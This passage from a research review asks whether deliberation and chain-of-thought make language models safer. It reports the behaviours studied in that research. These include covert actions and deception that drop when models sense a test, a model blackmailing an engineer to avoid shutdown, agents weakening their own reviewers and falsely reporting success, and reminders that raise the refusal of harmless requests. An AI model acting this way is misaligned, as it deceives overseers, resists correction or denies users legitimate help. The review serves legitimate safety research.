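An agent can do harm even when no user has made a harmful request. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports work with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, on "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. For instance, an agent might claim to have finished a job that it never did.

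Researchers applied deliberative alignment to two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, using a short set of rules against covert actions. The rules ban strategic deception, require the model to treat doubtful cases as violations, and allow no exceptions, even for the greater good. The tests covered more than 180 simulated situations, which other researchers had designed independently of the training.

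| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions by o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions by o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in conversations resembling ordinary use | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer, even though the test situations were unlike those in the training. But at the remaining rate of 0.4%, an agent would still act covertly in 4,000 of every million such situations, and OpenAI says some of the remaining failures were serious. In conversations closer to ordinary use, deception fell by only about half. The two kinds of test use different methods, so the gap between their results is hard to interpret.

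One possible reason for the gap is that models can recognise a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed passages from the chain of thought in which the model realised it was being evaluated, and rarer when they inserted such passages. The training had also made the models more likely to notice a test. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes that nobody is checking. OpenAI warns that this kind of training could also teach a model to hide its misconduct better, which would produce the same good scores.

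Both models already reasoned before acting, and OpenAI had used deliberative alignment on its o-series from the start, yet o3 acted covertly in 13% of the tests. The new training gave the models rules about this particular misconduct and practice in applying them. The improvement is good evidence that this training works, but little evidence about whether deliberation itself makes models safer.

### Why the studies disagree

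Part of the disagreement comes from the type of request. A model doesn't need 16,000 tokens to recognise that someone is asking how to rob a bank, so longer thinking adds little. It can help more when the model has to notice a harmful aim scattered through a long document, or check a planted instruction against what the user asked for. With borderline requests, a model can think for a long time about an unclear rule without making it any clearer. Wu and colleagues suggest that ambiguity is why longer thinking didn't increase refusals.

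Studies also reach different conclusions because some leave out over-refusal and others give it little weight. STAR-1 looks like a clear success in Jia and colleagues' safety scores, but Fu and colleagues' table shows a serious drawback in over-refusal. *ThinkSafe*'s overall safety figure averages three harmful compliance rates with one over-refusal rate, so a model that refused everything would score 25% (lower is better). On one DeepSeek model, *ThinkSafe*'s own method scored 19.1% and STAR-1 scored 13.6%, only 5.9 and 11.4 points better than refusing everything.

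The effect of extra thinking also depends on how safe the model was beforehand. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra inference-time compute adds the most robustness to models that are already robust, and proposes that it helps more when an attack resembles something in the model's training. This could explain why OpenAI's models gained more from longer thinking than some open models did. But text-davinci-003 was the safest of the three models that Shaikh and colleagues tested, and thinking step by step reduced its safety the most. Its safety training presumably covered when to refuse but not how to reason about whether to refuse, which models such as o1 had practised.

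"More thinking" can mean switching a thinking mode on or letting it run for longer. Jia and colleagues found Qwen3-8B less safe with thinking on than off, while Wu and colleagues found that the same model refused about as many harmful requests with 16,000 tokens of thinking as with 100. The two studies used different tests, but their results are compatible. Switching on a thinking mode may make a model less safe from the first few sentences of thinking, and continuing may then make no further difference.

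## Does the written deliberation decide the outcome?

In the open reasoning models studied most closely, researchers can usually predict a refusal before the model writes any reasoning. Most reversals in that reasoning don't change the outcome. But changing its opening word can turn many harmful answers into refusals, and on harder problems the answer develops as the model writes.

### Predicting a refusal from the first token

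The most direct test is *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, by Narutatsu Ri, Abhishek Panigrahi and Sanjeev Arora. They tested four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The models received 2,500 harmful requests, mostly disguised to get past safety training, and several thousand harmless requests that look harmful. Four other models judged whether each final response was a refusal.

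When a network processes a token, it produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, that reflects what it has computed so far. Ri and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the first token of each chain of thought. They fitted a probe, a simple formula that uses those numbers to score how likely the network is to refuse, and tested it on requests they had not used to fit it.

They measured the probe's success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen request the model went on to refuse has a higher score than a randomly chosen one it went on to fulfil. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored between 0.84 and 0.95 within the harmful requests and within the harmless ones, so it wasn't merely telling the two groups apart. Its yes-or-no predictions were right 76% to 88% of the time, averaged so that guessing would score 50%. The first word itself was almost useless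 for predicting the outcome.

Predictability alone doesn't show that the chain of thought has no effect on the outcome. A teacher who knows a class well can predict which pupils will get a long division right, but the pupils still have to do the division. Similarly, the hidden state might encode how dangerous a request looks, and the chain of thought might turn that information into a refusal. Ri and colleagues also accept that an early signal isn't a fault in itself, since some requests are clear enough to settle at once. They had to alter the text to find out what it contributes.

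### Cutting the reasoning short

For each request, Ri and colleagues generated eight chains of thought, took the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of each chain, and generated eight final responses from each portion. They scored the disagreement among those eight responses as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of refusals. An even split scores 1, a split of seven to one scores 0.44, and unanimity scores 0. With the first 20% of the chain, the average score was below 0.2 in every model, and it fell further as they included more of the chain.

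But an average of 0.2 could mean either that nearly every cut gives about 95% agreement, or that a fifth of the cuts give an even split and the rest are unanimous. In the second case, the outcome would still be undecided at a fifth of the cuts, and those may come from the requests where deliberation matters most. Agreement at one cut also doesn't mean that the rest of the chain has no effect. Most of the models complied less often when they had to answer after only part of their reasoning than when they answered after all of it.

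The researchers then compared responses with and without thinking, taking the majority outcome of 32 responses each way. The outcome was the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request, so thinking changed it for up to 30%. These changes didn't make any model better at handling both harmful and harmless requests. Thinking made Qwen, Olmo and Phi more willing to fulfil both kinds, and made GPT-OSS more inclined to refuse both.

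Lei and colleagues found that models often keep reasoning in their ordinary answers when thinking is turned off. If the models here did the same, this comparison understates the effect of reasoning. Forcing the models to think past the point where they would normally stop made little further difference.

### Changes of mind on the page

A chain of thought often reads like someone weighing a decision. For example, a sentence about how dangerous a request sounds may be followed by one about the user writing a novel. Ri and colleagues used three leading models to label each sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of the chains contained at least one change of stance.

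To test whether a change mattered, they cut the chain just before and just after it and drew 100 final responses from each cut. If the model refuses 97 times out of 100 before the remark about the novel and 96 times after it, the change in the reasoning made almost no difference to the outcome. Between 71% and 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect, and about three quarters came when at least 95% of the responses already agreed.

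The remaining changes affected the outcome, and 87% to 98% of them pushed it in the direction the text suggested. They occurred about once in every 5 to 11 chains, so genuine reconsideration is rare in these models but does happen.

The share of stance changes that seem to have no effect on the outcome may also be somewhat too high. All three labelling models agreed on only 64% of sentences, so some of these changes may be labelling errors, which would have no effect. With 100 responses on each side, a standard test would also miss many shifts smaller than about 14 percentage points when the outcome was evenly split.

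*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in poorly aligned reasoning models, the internal signal for refusal drops sharply in the last few tokens of the thinking, just before the answer begins. Cutting the thinking off made those models refuse more often, so in such cases the chain of thought does affect the outcome, but for the worse.

Writing down the right concern does not guarantee a safe answer either. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studied two small models trained to reason. Of the harmful responses that followed a chain of thought, 67% came after the model had explicitly raised a concern about safety or ethics.

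Ri and colleagues' results cover only moderate-sized open models and a single kind of decision, whether to refuse a request. They leave out deception, privacy and long conversations. The pattern in the first token's hidden state did recur in five more models, one with 32 billion parameters, but none is close to a frontier model. The harm was also mostly visible in the request itself. Fu and colleagues found that more thinking helped GPT-OSS-20B a great deal when it had to piece together a harmful aim from a long document.

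### Inserting a reminder

If models seldom stop to reconsider, a developer could prompt them to. The simplest method is a version of SafePath that needs no training and starts every chain of thought with "Let's think about safety first." Another method, PSR, pauses every 32 tokens to ask the model whether its text so far is harmful, and rewinds if the answer is yes.

In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue for a more selective method, SafeRemind. They noticed that questions such as whether a request breaks safety rules were common in the reasoning before safe responses and nearly absent before unsafe ones. These questions tended to appear when the model was unusually confident about its next token. SafeRemind therefore detects these moments and inserts an instruction to reconsider whether the request is harmful.

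With a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, this raised the share of responses judged safe from 45% to 90.5% on one set of harmful requests and from 53% to 90% on another. It needed no training, and the model's score on a mathematics test fell only from 88.4% to 86.2%. However, refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 4.4% to 19.2%, which Kim and colleagues call an inherent trade-off that developers can adjust. When a reminder was placed in every chain, all responses to the second set were judged safe, but refusals of harmless questions reached 31.6% and the mathematics score fell to 79.6%.

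The outcome seems especially sensitive to how the chain begins. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, forced two small DeepSeek models to begin their reasoning with a safety-related word such as "Safety". Harmful compliance fell from 37% to 4% in one model and from 49% to 20% in the other. This is compatible with Ri and colleagues' finding that the first word predicts almost nothing, since a word that hardly ever varies can't predict the outcome even if replacing it changes the outcome. Without the forced opening, the models that Yang and colleagues tested nearly always began with something like "Okay", even when they went on to refuse.

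Yang and colleagues also tested the full SafePath sentence and found that it raised over-refusal on XSTest from 5% to 22% in the first model and from 13% to 38% in the second. In a third, Qwen3-8B, harmful compliance fell from 5.8% to 0.3% while over-refusal rose only from 1.6% to 6%, a trade-off many developers would gladly accept.

### Better judgement or more refusals?

Ri and colleagues tested all three kinds of reminder on their four models and concluded that reminders either do little or reduce harmful compliance while increasing over-refusal. No reminder lowered both rates in any model. But a model can become both better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and more inclined to refuse, and the two rates alone don't separate these changes.

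Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, can separate them. Applied to refusals, the theory assumes that each request gets a suspicion score and that the model refuses when the score passes a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average. The distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, in standard deviations, is called *d*′ ("d-prime"), and it measures how well the model tells them apart. Lowering the threshold makes the model refuse more requests of both kinds but doesn't change *d*′.

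The calculation is:

*d*′ = *z*(share of harmful requests refused) − *z*(share of harmless requests refused)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Without a reminder, Olmo fulfilled 70.6% of the harmful requests, so it refused 29.4% of them. It also refused 21.2% of the harmless ones. Its *d*′ was −0.542 − (−0.800), or about 0.26. With the SafePath sentence, it refused 69.3% of the harmful requests and 49.1% of the harmless ones, and its *d*′ was 0.504 − (−0.023), or about 0.53.

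The last column below gives the threshold, calculated as minus half the sum of the two *z* values. A lower number means the model refuses more readily.

| SafePath reminder, before → after | Harmful compliance rate | Over-refusal rate | *d*′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 30.7% | 21.2% → 49.1% | 0.26 → 0.53 | 0.67 → −0.24 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 31.9% | 38.5% → 71.9% | 0.36 → −0.11 | 0.11 → −0.53 |
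| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 68.2% | 6.0% → 13.5% | 0.43 → 0.63 | 1.34 → 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 22.5% | 44.9% → 48.8% | 0.76 → 0.79 | −0.25 → −0.36 |

All four models became more likely to refuse. Olmo and Qwen also got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, while GPT-OSS barely changed and Phi got worse. With the reminder, Phi refused harmless requests that look harmful more often than disguised harmful ones, so its *d*′ fell below zero. Ri and colleagues' conclusion therefore describes Phi well but is too pessimistic about Olmo. However, Olmo still refused about half of the harmless requests, so it wouldn't be pleasant to use.

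All these values of *d*′ are low because the researchers chose difficult requests of both kinds. The calculation assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for harmful and harmless requests. If the widths differ, moving the threshold is enough to change the calculated *d*′. A lower threshold alone could explain Olmo's figures if suspicion varied about 1.35 times as widely among harmless requests as among harmful ones. It could also explain Phi's if suspicion varied about 2.2 times as widely among harmful requests as among harmless ones. Researchers would need results at several thresholds to rule out this explanation.

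SafeRemind did about as well as SafePath on Olmo and about as badly on Phi. Ri and colleagues didn't use quite the method that Kim and colleagues recommend, since they allowed up to three reminders per chain instead of one and used a different rule for when to insert them. Kim and colleagues' XSTest results are ambiguous in the same way. Refusals rose from 33.5% to 64.5% for harmful questions and from 4.4% to 19.2% for harmless ones, so *d*′ barely changed, from 1.28 to 1.24. But these refusals were counted by searching for typical refusal phrases, and a reply can be safe without containing one. When a model rated the content of the replies instead, the share of safe replies to the harmful questions rose from 75% to 96.5%.

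The reminders didn't make the reasoning more deliberative, at least by Ri and colleagues' measure. Changes of stance, including those that affected the outcome, became rarer in nearly every case. This suggests that reminders work mostly by setting the model's direction early, and less by making it reconsider. That isn't necessarily a bad sign, since a model that starts in the right direction has less to reconsider.

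### Does the text show what produced the answer?

A chain of thought can influence an answer and still leave out what influenced it most. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls this a shortcut, in which something in the prompt affects the answer without passing through the chain.

Researchers often test for shortcuts with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a note saying, for example, that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

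*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models and collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases, with individual models ranging from 40% to 90%. The improvement over 2025 is partly due to the method. DeepSeek-R1, which was also tested in 2025, scored 75% this time, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Judging the same chains of thought a second way also raised the overall figure from 70% to 83%.

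Acknowledgement rates varied widely between hints. Models acknowledged an answer key obtained by unauthorised access 79% of the time, the professor's opinion 54%, and a claim that they had given the same answer before only 36%. A monitor reading the reasoning would therefore catch rule-breaking more often than deference. A monitor reading only the final answers would catch much less of either, since a keyword search found the hint in about 88% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the answers.

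Training models to reason seems to make them more open. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than ordinary models. This training also makes models sound more reflective. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), self-correction appears in 21% to 55% of reasoning models' responses, compared with 3% to 15% for similar models without that training.

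Whether the self-correction is genuine seems to depend on how hard the problem is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used much larger models than Ri and colleagues did, with up to 671 billion parameters. On questions that mainly require recall, a probe could often identify the final answer near the start, while the text kept discussing the options as if the model were still undecided. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 went through all four choices three times without any change in its internal confidence. On graduate-level science questions, the probe did poorly at first and improved as the reasoning progressed.

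Boppana and colleagues also found that remarks such as "wait" usually reflected real uncertainty. They write that these turning points occur almost exclusively in responses with large internal shifts, but their figures for DeepSeek-R1 show a weaker pattern. Responses in which the model was confident from start to finish had about half as many turning points per step as other responses. The researchers found no consistent link between when a turning point occurred and when the probe's prediction shifted.

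In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models on yes-or-no tasks, including judging whether a social action was acceptable. Before a model wrote any reasoning, a probe of its internal activity could predict its social judgements almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.99). Prediction was weaker on logic problems (0.69 to 0.88), where a chain of thought helped most. When the researchers pushed the internal activity towards the opposite answer, the final answer often flipped, and the model sometimes invented facts to support it, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

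In the same study, replacing the reasoning with dots usually left the answer unchanged, but replacing it with a misleading argument often changed it. On questions about historical anachronisms, a misleading argument overturned more than half of the correct answers in every model, though the models barely needed reasoning to answer correctly. A model may therefore follow bad reasoning even when it doesn't need to reason, so reasoning that adds little to safety can still give an attacker something to manipulate.

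The chain is most informative when the model needs it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Emmons and colleagues suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't perform well without it. This fits He and colleagues' mathematics results, where the chain usually determined the answer. Plain harmful requests are closer to the recall questions. Yuan and colleagues' honesty dilemmas seem to fall in between, since the reasoning predicted honest recommendations much better than dishonest ones.

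### The same test on people

Two-response experiments are the nearest human equivalent. The first answer really is rushed: in *Adieu Bias*, people had three seconds to give it. Even so, people who end with the right answer have usually given it the first time, as in the experiments that Bago and De Neys report in *Fast logic?*

In the results for both people and models, what comes before any long deliberation usually determines the outcome, and complete reversals are uncommon. This counts against the prediction that safe answers typically come from slow thinking overriding an unsafe first inclination.

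But the experiments don't measure quite the same thing. A person's first answer is a decision, whereas a probe's score is a researcher's prediction. Turning off a model's thinking is a closer match, because it produces a real answer to compare with the one the model gives after thinking. People may also stick to a first answer because they have just given it, but Ri and colleagues' models answered afresh each time. A person may also deliberate a little in three seconds, while a model at its first token hasn't written any deliberation, though it may already have done a lot of hidden computation.

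Deliberation also affects people and models differently. In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, people's second answers contained modestly fewer errors than their first, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Ri and colleagues' models showed no comparable improvement from thinking, because they made fewer mistakes of one kind but more of the other. But the people were given problems with right answers they could work out, like the mathematics problems on which thinking clearly helps models. A fairer comparison would ask people and models whether to help with the same borderline requests, first quickly and then slowly.

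## What explains the changes better than two systems?

Deliberation changes what models do, but the two-systems theory has poorly predicted when deliberation will help and by how much. Six other explanations each fit some of the experimental results better. More than one can be true of the same scaffold, and none requires a second system. Developers should care which ones apply, because someone who thinks the benefit comes from extra computation will pay for longer reasoning, while someone who thinks it comes from training will pay for better examples.

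| Explanation | Where the improvement comes from | A result that would support it over the others |
|---|---|---|
| Serial computation | Written intermediate results let the model work out a hidden harmful aim | Harder inferences gain more, and filler of the same length doesn't help |
| Rules in the text | The answer depends on the text before it, including any rules | Pasting in the rule works as well as reasoning about it |
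| Training | Well-reasoned examples change the model's weights | The model stays safer when it answers without reasoning |
| Shift toward refusal | The model refuses more of everything | Refusals of harmless requests rise too, and *d*′ doesn't |
| Drift toward stable answers | Writing disturbs the model, and its firmest answer survives | Random noise moves answers the same way as reasoning |
| Independent review | The reviewer catches what the author missed | A different reviewer helps more than a second look by the same one |

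### Extra computation, with and without words

A chain of thought gives a model both more computation and more words. Researchers can separate the two by replacing the words with filler, such as a row of dots.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) note in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than when they answered directly. But the researchers also trained a tiny transformer on 3SUM, the task of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. It did better with filler dots than without them, and the advantage grew as the lists got longer, up to 12 items.

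Some large models now benefit from filler without any special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on linked equations. One problem gave *ab* = 51 and *da* = 2*ab* − 21, and asked for 3*da* − 79. Here *da* is 81, so the answer is 164. Filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. On a simpler addition task, dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences did about 10 points worse. Filler before the question didn't help.

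The researchers could also see some of the hidden work. To add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, a model has to find 74 and 6 and then sum them. On such questions, DeepSeek's internal activity typically held the first number over the early dots, the second over later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrong, its activity still held the two numbers but not the sum. Copying the activity at the dots from one question into another made the first question's answer much more likely, so the model was using what it had computed there.

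Dots are still no substitute for a chain of thought, because every dot goes through the same fixed number of layers and the model can't write down a result and build on it. Brauer and colleagues found that the computation over the dots looked like the model's ordinary single pass spread across more positions, and unlike a written derivation. Dots may therefore help a model look up two facts in parallel, but they shouldn't help it follow a long sequence of steps. This fits the results of He and colleagues, whose small transformers did no better than chance when filler replaced their written results.

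Neither filler study used harmful requests, so the most useful safety experiment would test filler dots on Fu and colleagues' requests with hidden aims. If the model needs written steps to piece the aim together, an equally long string of dots should produce little of the gain from thinking. Until someone runs that experiment, serial computation is still the best explanation of Fu and colleagues' result, because thinking helped more when the aim took more inference to work out. It explains very little about openly harmful requests, where longer thinking hardly changed how often Wu and colleagues' models refused.

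If this explanation is right, a developer should allow long reasoning for long documents and for agents whose actions add up over many steps, and save money by limiting it elsewhere. This advice may become outdated. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The more a model can reason this way, the less it gains from a chain of thought and the less people learn from reading one.

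### Rules as text

A written rule might help because it is in the model's context, whether the model recalled it, a program retrieved it or the developer pasted it in. If that is the whole explanation, an agent that only reads "orders over $10,000 need approval" should do as well as one that reads the rule and then writes a page of reasoning about it.

Several results fit the explanation that the changes depend on the content of the reasoning. Longer thinking helped Wu and colleagues' models when the prompt stated the rule, and starting the reasoning with a single safety-related word made Yang and colleagues' models much safer. The ideal experiment would vary the content of the reasoning and hold its length fixed. Cox and colleagues came closest to this, and found that misleading arguments often changed answers that dots did not.

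But the text doesn't always determine what a model does. Bandara and colleagues' agents twice went ahead after noting that their plan broke a rule, and other models have raised a safety concern and then given a harmful answer. Something else, presumably the weights, determines how much a written rule affects behavior.

The simplest scaffold to try is therefore the rule alone, placed just before the decision, with no instruction to deliberate. A developer could compare it with a full reasoning loop in an afternoon. Text from outsiders influences the answer in the same way, so it also makes sense to keep untrusted documents away from the rules in the model's input.

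### Training, with the reasoning as its carrier

Deliberation can also improve a model's behaviour by improving its training data. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which had found that its models sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. A lack of deliberation didn't seem to be the problem, because in a typical transcript the model reasoned that a shutdown would stop it from serving its assigned goal, called blackmail an ethical grey area and chose it anyway.

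In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved across three fictional tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well and reasons about its values | about 3% |
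| The same kind of data, scaled up to 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite | 19% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little. To get examples with better reasons, the researchers generated the responses with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and respect established rules. They deleted the instruction before training, much as OpenAI deletes the safety rules in deliberative alignment.

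The bottom two rows are the most interesting. In the advice data, a person faces the dilemma and Claude only talks to them, so the examples look quite unlike the tests. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. Almost all of the benefit depended on one step, in which a model reread each draft response beside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave) and rewrote it. That step is a deliberative scaffold, but it runs while the company is making the training data, so users of the finished model don't have to wait or pay for it.

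Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation that the user sees. None of this training data included a private chain of thought, which counts against the idea that a model must practise thinking privately to behave better. But it doesn't show that the trained model behaves well without reasoning. In a transcript from after the training, the model considers five options, including blackmail, before accepting the shutdown. The training may have worked partly by changing what the model writes before it acts.

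The experiment also doesn't completely isolate the reasons, because the added instructions and the rewriting probably changed the tone and detail of the responses as well as their arguments. The researchers got similar results when they cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts, but this equalises the number of examples, not necessarily their length.

Research on mathematics and other problem-solving suggests the same thing. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* describes work by Kang and colleagues in which reflection during an answer mostly confirmed what the model had already concluded. Training on reflective chains of thought, however, made the model's first attempts more accurate. Someone who saw such a model reflect and then answer correctly could easily mistake the effect of the training for an effect of the reflection.

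#### How far the training carries over

Training on near-copies of the tests lowered misbehaviour on the tests but not on Anthropic's separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have it. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it can stop a test from detecting a problem while leaving most of the problem in the model. The model trained on advice did best on the overall audit score for misbehaviour.

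Training models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a similar idea, with less encouraging results. Before the final stages of training, OpenAI trained one version of a model on documents about well-behaved AIs and another on documents about badly behaved ones. The two versions scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests. Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

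These results are compatible, since the models, documents and tests all differed, but nobody knows which difference matters. Training is still the explanation with the strongest experimental support here, because Kutasov and colleagues changed the content of the training and saw the behaviour change. This is a reason for developers to train on examples that explain good decisions in situations unlike the tests, and to use tests that they never train on. They should also test the trained model with its thinking off. If it stays just as safe, they can leave the thinking off.

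### A lower bar for refusing

Some of the apparent improvement is just extra caution without better judgement, as the *d*′ calculations for safety reminders suggested.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* adds two findings consistent with this explanation. The internal signal that predicts a refusal is weak through most of the user's prompt and rises sharply near its end, so a large part of the decision seems to form before the reasoning starts. The study also tested several ways of training models to reason about safety. These changed behaviour more than reminders did, but mostly by making models refuse too often, and they didn't meaningfully increase how often models really changed their decision while reasoning.

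But caution can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's o1 resisted attacks better than competing models while refusing fewer harmless requests. Thinking also made three of the four models Ri and colleagues tested more likely to comply with both harmful and harmless requests. And a general tendency to refuse doesn't explain why reasoning makes a model recommend honesty in a dilemma where neither option is a refusal.

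A developer who wants only extra caution can get it with almost no effort by starting the model's reasoning with a fixed sentence. This also causes more refusals. A bank might accept them from an agent that can move money, but a pharmacy's customers probably wouldn't accept them from its chatbot.

### Drift toward the stable answer

Yuan and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes models more honest partly because dishonest answers are easier to dislodge. Some invented numbers show how this could work without a single good argument. Suppose that with each paragraph a model writes, a dishonest answer has a 20% chance of becoming honest, and an honest answer has a 2% chance of becoming dishonest. Out of 100 dilemmas, the model starts out honest on 80. After one paragraph, it is honest on

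80 × 0.98 + 20 × 0.20 = 82.4

and with more paragraphs the number levels off at 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.02), or about 91 in 100. Longer reasoning produces more honesty, with diminishing returns, roughly as a believer in deliberation would expect. But if the two chances were swapped, the same process would drag the model down to about 9 in 100.

So a test could prove the explanation wrong, but neither group ran one. Researchers could disturb a model with random noise, see which answers stay the same, and use that to predict which way reasoning will shift its answers on other tasks. If the explanation is right, the selfish choice should be the stable one in Li and Shirado's games, where reasoning made models less cooperative.

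The existing evidence is suggestive. Besides the results with noise, Yuan and colleagues found that when reasoning turned a model honest, its honest stretches tended to get longer as it wrote (an average correlation of 0.77 between a stretch's length and its place in the sequence). Dishonest stretches also tended to get longer (0.57), so some of the lengthening may come from a model continuing in line with whatever it has already written, honest or not.

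The source of the stability is also unclear. Yuan and colleagues studied only models that had already been trained to follow instructions, and they ask whether that training makes dishonest answers fragile. If it does, then drift describes how the effects of training show up while a model writes, and isn't a real alternative to the training explanation.

A developer who thinks drift explains the changes could skip the reasoning and take a majority vote over several quick answers. If a model has an 80% chance of answering a dilemma honestly on each independent try, the majority of five tries will be honest 94% of the time, but if the chance is 20%, voting lowers it to 6%. Voting is therefore safe only where the developer already knows that the model is more likely than not to answer honestly.

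### A reviewer who makes different mistakes

Independent review needs no theory about what happens inside a model. Suppose an agent checks its own plans and misses 10% of the harmful ones, and a reviewer also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both will miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of harmful plans. If they miss exactly the same plans, the reviewer adds nothing and 10% still get through. In between, when each check has the same miss rate *m* and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the share that both miss is

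*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

With *m* at 10% and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 3.7%, nearly four times the figure for independent errors. Making the reviewer's mistakes different from the author's can therefore help more than making the reviewer slightly more accurate.

Review also blocks some harmless actions. If each of two checks wrongly blocks 5% of them, independently, and either check can stop an action, together they block 9.75%. The second check still improves judgement as well as adding caution, because *d*′, which measures how well harmful actions are distinguished from harmless ones, rises from about 2.9 to 3.6. If the two checks made identical errors, *d*′ would stay at about 2.9.

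It is hard to get a reviewer whose errors differ from the author's. When Weatherhead and colleagues' models failed a second time, they usually failed in the same way as before, and a model reviewing its own work may also repeat its errors. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes how even a separate reviewer can lose its independence. Agents that launch their own reviewers sometimes give them instructions that make the review much less serious. Agents also sometimes write reports that convince a reviewer they have succeeded when they haven't, occasionally even when the reviewer has been told to look for that exact kind of cheating. These observations come from working with the models and don't include measured rates, but they show how an agent's errors can reach the reviewer through the instructions and reports it writes.

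The remedy is to control what passes between the agent and the reviewer. The developer, not the agent, should write the reviewer's instructions, and the reviewer should see the user's original request and the proposed action without the agent's justification. Redwood Research reports that reviewers told not to trust existing write-ups give a reasonable picture in fairly straightforward cases. Using a different model as the reviewer, or ordinary code for rules that code can check, should further reduce the overlap in what the two checkers miss. Developers can measure that overlap by giving both checkers the same known bad plans and counting how many get past both.

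### Could these be how a second system works?

Someone can accept all six explanations and still hold the two-systems theory. Explaining how muscle cells contract doesn't show that the heart isn't a pump. Serial computation, written rules and trained habits might together make up System 2 in a language model, and describing these parts is not in itself a reason to reject the label.

That reply is correct but incomplete. Calling the heart a pump is useful because it lets us make predictions without knowing about the cells, such as that a leaking valve will make the heart work harder. "System 2" would have to support similar predictions about models, and it doesn't help where the six explanations disagree. A developer can't use it to predict whether dots would uncover a hidden aim as well as sentences do, whether a model will stay safe with its thinking off, or whether noise would make it more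 honest. If anything, the term is misleading about review, since System 2 is supposed to correct a person's errors from inside the same head.

In Halimeh and colleagues' shopping experiment, dual-process theory correctly predicted the effect of reasoning on both nudges, which the defender could cite as support. The simpler idea that reasoning helps a model use relevant information can also account for both effects, since a preselected product carries little information.

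Patterns of activity inside the models may offer a better explanation. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* describes studies that found patterns researchers can strengthen or weaken to make a model reflect or backtrack more. Models seem to have these patterns before anyone trains them to reason, and the training seems mainly to teach them when to use the patterns. This is a little like already having a System 2 and learning when to use it. If one such pattern controlled a model's inference, rule-following and honesty, the System 2 label would predict that anything that weakened the pattern would damage all three. So far, the effects have not changed together. More thinking uncovers hidden aims but does not affect refusals of plain requests, reminders increase refusals while changes of mind become rarer, and reasoning has made some models more honest and others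 more selfish.

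## How would a model know when to deliberate?

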